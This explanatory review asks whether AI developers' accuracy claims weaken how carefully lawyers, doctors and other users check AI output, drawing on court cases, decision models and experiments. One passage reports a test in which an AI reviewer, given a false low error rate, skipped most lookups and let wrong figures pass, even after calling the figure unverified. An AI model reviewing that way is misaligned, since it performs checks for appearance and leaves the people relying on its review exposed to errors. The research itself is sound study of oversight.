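# Do developers' claims about AI capability make people check its output less well?

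## Capability claims, checking and calibrated trust

AI developers publish many claims about how well their systems perform, from product names and launch posts to test scores and user documentation. Users have to decide how closely to check a system's output before acting on it. Researchers in computer science and human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have begun to ask whether these claims affect how closely users check, and whether errors get through as a result.

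Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a 40-year career, drafted two appeal briefs with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, and filed them without properly checking the citations. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit found that the authorities he cited were real but three of the quotations were not genuine. Casetext, which first sold CoCounsel, had advertised in 2023 that the tool "does not make up facts", as quoted in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI legal research tools. Nobody has established whether that promise, or any other, contributed to Howe's mistake.

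A capability claim is any statement by a developer or vendor about how well a system performs. A product's name can be one, since "CoCounsel" suggests a fellow lawyer and a higher version number suggests a better model. A demonstration shows the system succeeding at a task the developer picked. A benchmark score reports results on a standard set of test questions, while an accuracy figure gives a success or error rate for some job. In 2024, for example, a Thomson Reuters executive said the company's method cut hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up) "to nearly zero". Documentation describes what a system is for, how it did in testing and where it fails. Disclaimers such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" are also capability claims, although they state a limitation.

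When Thomson Reuters (2025) launched a new version of CoCounsel, its announcement both invited professionals to "move beyond prompting and start delegating" and promised "human oversight by design". A year later, Thomson Reuters (2026) presented the next version as a route to "trusted work product". In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle false AI answers, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) argue that marketing like this can suppress the skepticism that a disclaimer should raise. This is a hypothesis, and they say the effect of any particular label needs to be tested in experiments.

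An overclaim is a capability claim that exceeds the system's real performance in the user's setting, even if the claim is literally true. LexisNexis, a rival publisher, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Every link could open a genuine document and the answer could still misdescribe what the document says, as happened in Howe's briefs. Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal queries to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly asserted that a source supported it, and each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They tested the 2024 versions and did not include CoCounsel.

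Downstream oversight is the checking and correction of a system's output by those who use or deploy it, as opposed to testing by its developer. Some overseers are end users who want an answer for themselves. Others are professionals, such as lawyers and doctors, who sign off work that other people depend on. Organisations that deploy a system are also overseers, because they decide whether anyone has the time or the duty to review its output. Different people may read the sales material, run the tool and answer for the result. In Howe's office, for example, a staff member uploaded the court documents to CoCounsel, and Howe then worked on the draft and filed it.

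### Trust, reliance and verification

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review that later work on AI advice still builds on, distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer or changing one's own to match it. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire and reliance by recording what people decide.

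Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, so strictly it comes one step after belief. But when 418 people in the UK judged AI predictions about skin lesions for *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), they could barely distinguish their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy. For most purposes, "trust" can therefore mean the belief that a system will perform well.

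Verification means checking an output against something other than the system's own statements before relying on it. Opening a cited case counts, but asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not. Time spent working on the draft does not count either, so the six hours Howe spent supplementing what CoCounsel had written were not verification. Blanchard and colleagues caution that a person can attempt verification and still miss an error, or suspect that an answer is wrong and use it anyway.

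Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's real reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution (how finely trust follows differences in capability) and specificity (whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system). If a legal tool almost always names a genuine case but often misquotes it, a lawyer who knows only the tool's overall success rate may be right about the average but check the names too much and the quotations too little. A developer who publishes only one headline figure doesn't help users avoid this mistake. Both the success rate a user hears about (stated accuracy) and the one the user sees while working (observed accuracy) can be poor guides to the next task.

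In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two ways that reliance on automation goes wrong, which they called misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on the people left in it, and they noted that abuse can itself promote misuse and disuse.

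Research on AI advice uses narrower definitions. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on people who search for information with chatbots, overreliance means accepting wrong outputs and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. Underreliance also covers checking more than the risk warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it misses, because it comes from a machine. Ventura and colleagues use the usual division into errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person overlooks something the machine did not flag. A lawyer who files an invented quotation makes an error of commission, while one who never learns of an adverse precedent because the tool left it out makes an error of omission. Checking the citations the tool did provide will not reveal the missing precedent.

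### Less checking and worse checking

A person who checks less after reading a favourable claim may be right to do so. If a tool misquotes one source in 10,000, a lawyer who learns this and stops opening every case saves hours at very little risk. If the tool instead misquotes one source in ten while its vendor still advertises one in 10,000, the lawyer will behave the same way, and about three misquotations will reach the court in a brief with 30 quotations. The lawyer checks the same amount in both cases, but oversight has gone wrong only in the second.

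A capability claim therefore degrades oversight only if overseers let through more errors that do harm than they would with accurate information about the AI. Harmless slips don't count, and neither does a lawyer's decision to check less when accurate information would justify it. How low the error rate must be before it makes sense to skip a check depends on how much effort the check takes and how much harm a missed error would do.

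Checking can also get worse without becoming less frequent. If a developer promises genuine citations, a lawyer might confirm only that each case exists and miss every misquotation. A log would still show 30 checks for 30 citations. Understating a system's ability may also do harm, even if fewer errors get through, because people may waste hours on verification or abandon a tool that works.

An experiment that finds people check AI output less after reading a glowing description of the system has not yet shown harm. Showing harm requires output with known errors, so that the experimenter can count how many go unnoticed, and a comparison group that received an accurate description. A group that received a pessimistic description cannot be the only baseline, because its members may be checking more than the risk warrants.

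### Four links from claim to missed error

For developers' claims to make people check less well, four things have to be true:

1. The claim reaches the person who does the checking.
2. It changes what that person believes about the system.
3. The belief changes how, or how much, the person checks.
4. The changed checking lets through costly errors that accurate information would have stopped.

It is unclear whether any claims about CoCounsel reached Howe. Thomson Reuters announced the new CoCounsel on 5 August 2025, and Howe's office acquired CoCounsel that same month, but he told the court that he was not familiar with the program. The judges asked who wrote the briefs, whether AI was involved and how Howe had checked the citations, but not what he had read or heard about the tool. Laboratory studies avoid this problem by showing participants the claim on screen, but they therefore cannot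 measure how often such claims reach people outside the laboratory. People also hear claims second-hand. Lee and See describe a 1995 experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate cancelled the effect.

The second link has better support. Lee and See point out that new users have no track record to go on, so early trust can rest on a statement of what the system is for. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 participants one of six language models, after showing them a landing page that described the model accurately, overstated it or understated it. The descriptions shifted people's impressions before use, and part of the gap remained after three tasks with the model. Participants who had read the inflated description also wrote more commands and fewer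 collaborative messages. The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, not the description. However, the experiment did not measure verification, and the tasks (recreating an image, writing an outreach message, inventing funny acronyms) offered few factual errors to catch, so the result on quality gives little reassurance about errors.

The third link is the least secure. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, time and confidence in one's own skill also affect it. In a 1993 experiment they recount, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Interviews with students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found low trust in AI alongside heavy reliance on it. One student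 explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, directly tested the link between trust and checking in a survey of 153 people, nearly all of them frequent chatbot users. About two-thirds agreed that they double-check chatbot information before acting on it. The correlation between this answer and general trust in chatbots was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17, where −1 would mean that checking falls perfectly consistently as trust rises. This result challenges the assumption that more trusting users are less careful, but it is weak evidence that trust and checking are unrelated. The survey measured each with a single question, most respondents were students, and people were reporting on their own diligence. When Pyae removed five respondents who had given the same answer to every scaled question, the correlation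 moved to −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04, so it remains quite possible that people who trust chatbots more check them modestly less.

Researchers often measure whether people rely on AI output without measuring whether they check it. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine skepticism. If an experimenter sees only the final decision, they can't tell whether a participant who accepted an error had checked the output and missed it or had never checked. Most of the cues in those studies were features of the answer, such as cited sources or expressions of doubt, rather than a developer's statements about the system.

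Most studies test one or two links. An experimenter can test links two to four together by randomly giving participants either an inflated or an accurate claim, planting errors in the output and counting how many remain after participants check it. If more errors remain under the inflated claim, the harm is real, whatever happened in between. If there is no difference, the experiment can't show which link failed.

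Each kind of evidence can test only some of the links between developers' claims and how well people check AI output. Theory can show when a stated error rate should change how much a person checks, but not whether people behave that way. Controlled experiments on accuracy figures, promotional wording and warnings can establish cause, but only for participants who had no choice about reading the claim. Studies of benchmarks and documentation compare what developers publish with what systems do, but don't examine how readers respond. Surveys cover ordinary use but depend on self-report. Usage records don't depend on self-report, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that conversation logs record what users say next and leave their beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. Court and regulatory records contain real errors with real consequences, but only the errors that somebody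 noticed. For example, the Sixth Circuit first became suspicious of Howe's main brief because its file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

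## When a stated error rate should change how much people check

Checking an AI output makes sense when the expected saving is greater than the cost of the check. The saving depends on how likely the output is to contain an error, how likely the check is to catch it, and how much an uncaught error would cost. A user should therefore check when:

error probability × chance of catching the error × loss from an error > cost of the check

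A developer's stated error rate supplies only the error probability. The other numbers depend on the user's work.

Suppose checking an AI output costs a firm $8 of staff time and catches 80% of errors, and each error that gets through costs $200. At the vendor's stated error rate of 2%, a check would save $3.20 on average (0.02 × 0.8 × $200), so a firm that believes the vendor won't spend $8 on it. If the real rate is 10%, the same check saves $16 on average and is worth doing.

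| Real error rate | Total cost of checking nothing | Total cost of checking everything |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4,000 (20 errors get through) | $8,800 (4 errors get through) |
| 10% | $20,000 (100 errors get through) | $12,000 (20 errors get through) |

If the real rate is 10%, believing the vendor costs the firm an extra $8,000. If the vendor's 2% is correct, the firm is right not to check, even though checking everything would catch 16 more errors.

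The two policies cost the same at an error rate of 5%, so a false claim does harm here only if it moves the firm's estimate from one side of 5% to the other. A vendor that states 6% when the true rate is 10% has overclaimed, but the firm will still check everything. An advertised improvement from 2% to 0.1% won't change the firm's behaviour either, because it had already stopped checking at 2%.

An 80% catch rate is generous. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI review of clinical notes, cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors. If the firm's staff catch 30%, the break-even error rate rises to about 13%. A real rate of 10% would be below that, so the firm should skip this check whatever the vendor claims, and look for a better check or tool.

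It also matters who bears the loss. If an employee bears only $50 of the $200, a check is worth $4 to that employee at a 10% error rate, and even an honest vendor would not persuade them to put in $8 worth of effort on it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that a rational worker whose stakes differ from the employer's in this way may hand a task to AI and skip the checks without any bias or false belief. If the worker also overestimates the AI's accuracy, delegating without checking lowers the quality of the work in a wider range of cases.

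### Deciding how long to look

A reviewer can also choose how long to spend on a check. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out the best length of time when each extra minute of looking is less likely than the last to turn up an error. In Lijo's example, finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. Suppose the reviewer believes the error rate is a tenth of what it really is. If the real rate is above about 8.5%, the reviewer spends about 12 minutes less on each task, lets through ten times as many errors, and loses 33.5 minutes per task overall. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. These figures depend on the assumed search process, but whatever that process, underestimating the error rate never leads to more checking or fewer missed errors in Lijo's model.

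Lijo tested this on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, reviewed financial briefs containing nine figures each and could look up the company filings behind them. The prompt set a price for each lookup and each missed error, which made a full check worthwhile at any error rate above 4.5%. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, the model looked something up in all 40 reviews and missed no wrong figures. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Adding an instruction to treat track-record claims as unverified barely helped, as the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing in 26 of 40 reviews.

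This clearly shows that stating a false error rate can let errors through by reducing checking. However, it involved only one model, whose prompt stated the costs, and people rarely do this arithmetic explicitly.

### How experience should correct a claim

A claim should matter less as a user gathers their own evidence. One way to model this is to treat the claim as a number of imaginary past observations. Suppose a user gives "95% accurate" the weight of 20 observations, 19 right and one wrong. If the user then sees 20 real outputs and 16 are right, the new estimate is 35 out of 40, or 87.5%. After 100 real outputs with 80 right, it is 99 out of 120, or 82.5%, close to the observed 80%.

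The right weight for a developer's claim depends on both the size of the test and how closely it resembles the user's work. A score from 10,000 exam questions may deserve very little weight from someone who drafts contracts. If the user gives the 95% claim the weight of 200 observations instead of 20, their accuracy estimate after those 100 outputs is still 90%, which implies an error rate half the real one.

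If the firm gave the 2% claim the weight of 20 observations and the real error rate was 10%, its estimate would pass the 5% line after about a dozen outputs. With a weight of 200, it would take about 120. Both figures assume that the firm finds out whether each output was right, but a firm that believes the claim has stopped checking. **A claim that stops people checking also stops them gathering the evidence that would correct it.** Some errors come to light anyway, as when a program crashes or a judge looks up a quotation. But many users never learn which of their outputs were wrong, so they go on believing the claim.

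Spot checks can test a stated error rate cheaply. By a standard statistical rule that Lijo applies to AI, a user who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below some limit needs to check a number of outputs equal to about three divided by that limit, and find no errors. For the firm's 5% limit, that means 59 outputs, or $472 of checking, against the $8,000 it stands to lose by believing a false claim. But this works only if the checks catch nearly all errors. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors would find mistakes in 3% of outputs when the real rate was 10%, and could easily conclude that the vendor's 2% was about right.

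People who do see results weigh them less evenly than this arithmetic does. The latest success or failure tends to affect their estimate of an aid's reliability too much, and they are slow to update that estimate when reliability changes. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that seeing outcomes generally raised people's trust in an accurate system over time, but that right after relying on the system had hurt them, their trust dropped and their next prediction was worse.

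Extra care after a failure may not last either. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated tests did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the task came straight after one with visibly failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The last figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

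The programmers also saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the other three. They then fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36, but their confidence hardly changed. Across both rounds, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had missed the defect. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. With their redesigned display for reviewing an AI agent's work, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A user's sense of having checked well is therefore weak evidence for or against a developer's claim.

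### An average does not show which outputs to check

Even an accurate error rate is only an average. Suppose the firm's 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors, 10 in the 800 routine outputs and 90 in the 200 difficult ones. If the firm knows only the 10% average, it does best to check everything, at a total cost of $12,000. If it also knows that most of the errors are in the difficult outputs, it can check only those and reduce the total to $7,200.

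Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two kinds of knowledge. They object to the usual definition of overreliance as accepting wrong outputs. If an AI is right nine times in ten and a user has no way to tell which answer is wrong, accepting all ten is the best the user can do, yet by the usual definition one of those decisions is overreliance. Guo and colleagues instead measure how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare this with how often an ideal decision-maker would follow it given the same information. They then divide the person's lost performance into two parts:

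- **Reliance loss** comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall.
- **Discrimination loss** comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in 70, and the case files contain enough information to tell which 70. The ideal user follows the AI in exactly those cases and gets all 100 right. Someone who also follows it 70 times, but picks the cases at random, gets about 58 right, which is worse than the 70 they would get by always following it. The gap between this user and the ideal one is entirely discrimination loss, because both follow the AI equally often. A published accuracy figure can reduce reliance loss by correcting a user's idea of how often the AI is right, but it doesn't help them choose between cases.

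Confidence scores for individual outputs could help if they are accurate, but this is harder to establish than average accuracy. *The Verification Tax* (2026) shows that the number of labelled examples needed to verify confidence scores grows rapidly as errors become rarer. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 14,000 questions, a flaw in a model's confidence scores had to be about 4.7 times as large as a difference in accuracy to be detectable.

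Whether a high error rate justifies more checking depends on the kind of error as well as its location. Checking citations will almost never catch an omission, so even a high rate of omissions is not a reason to do it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, points out that the only way to find a missing precedent is to redo the research.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Research on complacency suggests that staff may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, whereas the firm's calculation assumed they catch 80% either way. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire on the subject, defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less than one should, which leads to failures. Complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment the paper describes, people detected more failures when the automation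 was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

Complacent people check too little, but even people who do check miss more when there is seldom anything to find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage or tumours in scans. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they would report one. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is probably too high because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. People's ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. Caruso and colleagues found no sign that professionals were less prone to the effect than novices. They also cite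 experiments in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) notes that the bias does not average out across people as random noise would. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the effect, including pairing searchers and making them slow down. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also produced more false alarms.

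For capability claims, it matters whether people miss more errors because errors are rare or because they expect them to be rare. Caruso and colleagues think expectation plays a large part. Rarity increased misses more when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, since they mostly learned that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people became readier to report a target after false feedback exaggerated how many they had missed.

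If a developer's statement can create the same expectation, it could make people catch fewer errors even if they check just as many outputs. Suppose the firm still checks all 1,000 outputs, but staff expect few errors and so catch 50% of them instead of 80%. At a real error rate of 10%, the total cost rises from $12,000 to $18,000, nearly as much as not checking. This is speculative, because most of the experiments changed how often targets appeared rather than what people had heard beforehand, and comparing a quotation with its source is quite unlike scanning an image.

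### When a broken promise costs more trust than it gained

In the updating model, a user who hears an inflated claim never ends up trusting the system less than one who hears an honest claim. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time. One user hears "95% accurate", another hears "80% accurate", and each gives the claim the weight of 20 observations. After 20 outputs with 16 right, the first user's estimate is 87.5% and the second's is 80%. The gap shrinks with more evidence, but the first user's estimate stays higher.

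Expectation violation is the idea that people judge a system partly by how far it falls short of what they expected, so a failure reduces trust more after a grand promise than after a modest one. If the effect is large enough, the user who heard "95%" will end up below 80%. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), when an AI agent's description had suggested low competence, participants rated it as more usable after working with it and were keener to adopt it. They were less forgiving of mistakes when they had expected high competence. Beggiato and Krems looked for a similar pattern among drivers who had received different descriptions of a cruise-control system.

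Two findings about robots point the same way, though less directly, because people's expectations came from the robot's own earlier behaviour rather than a manufacturer's claim. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a failure reduced trust more sharply if the previous failure had been mild than if it had been severe, apparently because people who had already seen a severe failure expected less. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites a finding that a robot which promises to do better and then fails loses more trust than one that had used a simpler way of making amends.

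People may also have high expectations that did not come from a developer. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids, possibly because they expect machines to be flawless and overreact when one errs. An honest accuracy figure could then raise trust by preparing people for some mistakes. If an inflated figure causes trust to collapse, the main harm is that people rely on the aid too little.

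### Does trust predict acceptance?

A claim that changes trust affects oversight only if trust changes what people do. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, making 30 decisions each. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

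The more people trusted the AI, the more likely they were to switch to its answer the next time they disagreed with it. Across trust levels, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

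Those correlations overstate the link because Srinivasan and Thomason averaged all the decisions made at each trust level before calculating them, which removed most of the variation between individual decisions. They also did not assign trust at random, so people who trusted the AI may have differed in other ways, such as having less faith in their own answers.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, found that people who trusted the AI more agreed with it more overall, with a correlation of 0.43. But within each of the study's three groups, which saw different explanations or none, the correlation was negative: −0.35 in two groups and a statistically insignificant −0.17 in the third. The overall correlation therefore seems to reflect differences between the groups, and does not show that a more trusting person will agree with the AI more.

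People may also check an answer before accepting it. Pyae's survey found almost no relation between trust in chatbots and self-reported checking, but one of the fact-checkers said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". There is reasonably good evidence that trust makes people more likely to accept answers, at least when they get constant feedback, but it remains uncertain whether trust makes them check less.

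### Predictions that experiments can test

The theories above predict different results when one group of participants gets an inflated accuracy figure and another gets the true one:

| If this is the main influence | Before participants see any results | After they have seen many results |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing costs and benefits | The inflated group checks less and misses more errors, but only if the claim crosses the break-even line | The gap closes as evidence outweighs the claim |
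| Expectation violation | The inflated group checks less | The inflated group checks more than the accurate group |
| Expecting errors to be rare | Both groups may check equally often, but the inflated group misses more of the errors it looks at | The gap shrinks as participants learn that errors are common |
| Time pressure or low personal stakes | No difference | No difference |

To tell these apart, an experimenter has to record checks as well as missed errors, and vary what participants learn about their results. Yin and colleagues, for instance, compared the effects of stated and observed accuracy. Varying the cost of a check would also help. If people weigh costs and benefits, a false claim should do the most damage when a check is worth its cost at the real error rate but not at the stated one. For the firm, that is a check costing between $3.20 and $16. An experiment in which checking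 is free, or too slow to be worthwhile, could find no effect even if claims do considerable harm elsewhere.

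## Experiments that vary the stated accuracy

An experimenter can test whether an accuracy figure changes what people do by showing everyone the same AI predictions and varying only the figure. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments of this kind, with 3,793 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

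### The same predictions with different figures

In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read a profile of one dater, including that person's ratings of their partner, and predicted whether the dater would want to meet the partner again. They then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer. Some participants got no accuracy figure. The others read that the model's predictions were correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in an earlier test, and saw a reminder with every prediction. Halfway through, participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

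Yin and colleagues built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on a test set of 500 daters, so each stated figure was true of that test set. But all four models made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment, and the 95% figure was too high for those dates.

Before the feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than people who had read a lower figure or none. A figure of 70% had much the same effect as 60% or no figure, and 95% much the same as 90%. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often participants switched before the feedback and only 1.4% after it, though the effect was still statistically significant. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

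*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), a later study of loan decisions, gives a more concrete measure of the initial effect. Participants' final answers matched the model's about 75% of the time when no accuracy was stated and about 80% of the time when the stated accuracy was 90% or 95%.

The other two experiments varied the observed accuracy as well:

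| Participants | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy in the first half | Did the stated figure affect switching after feedback? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but less than before |
| 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | Yes at 100%, no detectable effect at 55% |
| 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at all three levels |

The results for a model that was right 55% of the time seem to conflict. Yin and colleagues suspect that the gap between 60% and 90% was too small for their sample to reveal an effect, while the gap between 50% and 90% was large enough. The 50% figure may also be a special case. A coin toss is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so people who are told a model is 50% accurate have little reason to follow it.

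In every group, final answers matched the model's more often after the feedback than before it. This included people who had read 95% and then saw 80%, although expectation violation predicts that they would follow the model less. Participants seem to have compared the model's score with their own rather than with the original claim, and only 3.4% of them had done as well as the model. The one hint of a backlash was that, among people who had read 90% and then saw 55%, even those who scored below 55% themselves did not follow the model significantly more afterwards.

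However, this was a mild test of how people react when a system's performance differs from what they expected, because participants saw only a total and never an individual mistake. Yin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it predicted better than humans did.

Following the model more often probably did participants no harm. Nearly all of them were less accurate than the model, so those who believed the inflated 95% figure and switched to the model's answer more often would usually have ended up with more correct answers. The experiment also had no group that read the true figure of 80%. It therefore shows that a stated accuracy changes how often people follow an AI, but not that overstating it makes people miss errors they would have caught if they had read the true figure.

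Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used the same task with 1,224 people and again found an effect. Among participants whose model was right 55% of the time, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised switching by 5.5 percentage points before any feedback, which changed about one final answer in 35. Participants discounted the stated accuracy heavily, since a 30-point difference raised their average belief that a given prediction was right by only 2.7 points. Working alone, participants got 54% of these dates right, so switching to a model that got 55% right made little difference to their scores.

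### When beliefs change but behaviour does not

*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (Barg-Walkow and Rogers, 2016) did include a group that was told the correct figure. Participants did two tasks at once and had an automated aid that was 75% reliable. An introduction described the aid as 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, depending on the group. One experiment lasted two days and the other four, so participants had far longer to get to know the aid than the speed-dating participants.

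At first, people expected the aid to be as reliable as the figure they had read. After the first day, those who had read 90% estimated its reliability about correctly, but those who had read 60% underestimated it until the end. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found few differences between the groups in how they used the aid, and concluded that incorrect figures do not appear to affect use.

Surprisingly, only the low figure had a lasting effect. Both false figures were 15 points from the truth, so a user who updated evenly would have corrected them at the same speed. This may be because failures affect trust more than successes do, as Yu and colleagues found in a simulated factory task that Yin and colleagues describe. Each failure would then help correct a claim of 90% but would seem to confirm a claim of 60%.

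In an earlier project from the same university, *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009), younger and older adults received differing descriptions of an automated alerting system in a simulated warehouse. Even subtle differences in the description changed how much people depended on the system. The effect lasted through some successes and failures, then faded as people gained experience and began to respond to the kinds of error the system made.

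Doctors have also been hard to influence with an accuracy figure. In *Are GP Residents Taking Prior Information on AI Accuracy into Account*, Schulz, Zwaan and colleagues (2026) asked 83 doctors training for general practice to judge whether skin lesions in 50 photographs were malignant. The doctors gave their own diagnosis, saw a suggestion attributed to an AI tool, and could then change their answer. They read that the tool had a higher accuracy for one block of images and a lower accuracy for the other. Schulz and colleagues had made up the suggestions, which were equally accurate in both blocks.

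The description had no detectable effect on how much the doctors relied on the tool (p = 0.319) or on how accurate their final diagnoses were (p = 0.923). These p-values do not rule out a modest effect, but each doctor saw both descriptions, which should have made the contrast easy to notice.

The favourable description made the doctors more confident. On a 10-point scale, their average confidence rose from 6.81 before seeing any suggestion to 7.05 with the supposedly better tool and 6.89 with the supposedly worse one. The difference between the tools was small, but accuracy did not differ at all. Overconfident doctors may be less likely to ask for a second opinion, though those in the experiment could not ask for one.

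A study by He and colleagues tested whether people fail to use accuracy figures because they don't understand them. In the main experiment, 281 people made 10 loan decisions with advice from a system that was right in seven of them. One group got no figure, another read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read the same figure with a comparison to make it more familiar. Each person in the third group saw a comparison with either five-day weather forecasts, the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

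Neither the figure nor the comparisons detectably changed how often people followed the advice. Final accuracy was 54% with no figure, 55% with the figure alone and 48% with a comparison. He and colleagues suggest that the comparisons drew attention to the system's potential for error, which made it seem riskier than people's own judgement. Some comparisons also failed simply because they were unfamiliar. One participant complained, "I've never experienced the punctuality of a French train." In a follow-up, 248 people each saw all three comparisons, which still did not lead them to rely on the system appropriately.

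In this experiment, accepting the advice more often would have helped. The system was right 70% of the time, while people in a small pilot study without advice were right 43% of the time. Guo and colleagues note that in many studies where an AI is more accurate than people, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone. In the view of He and colleagues, participants overrated their own ability. If so, a better explanation of the system's accuracy wouldn't help much. A participant's general tendency to trust automation did predict how often they switched, with a correlation of 0.27.

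### A figure for the system and a score for each output

A general accuracy claim covers everything a system does, whereas a confidence score estimates the chance that a particular answer is right. The scores are calibrated if, for example, answers with a score of 0.9 turn out to be right 90% of the time. Even calibrated scores may not help anyone decide which answers to check, as when a tool that is right 90% of the time gives every answer a score of 0.9.

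Bad scores can do harm even if the headline figure is correct. Consider again the firm whose 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors, 90 of them in 200 difficult outputs. Suppose its AI tool gives 200 outputs a score of 0.55 and the other 800 a score of 0.99, and staff check only the low-scoring ones:

- If the low scores fall on the difficult outputs, they are accurate, and the total cost is $7,200.
- If the low scores fall on outputs at random, the 200 checks cover only about 20 errors. Staff catch 16 of these and miss the other 84 errors in the batch, for a total cost of $18,400.

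Checking everything would cost $12,000. The vendor could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy in either case. An inflated general claim makes people check too little, whereas miscalibrated confidence scores can make them check the wrong outputs.

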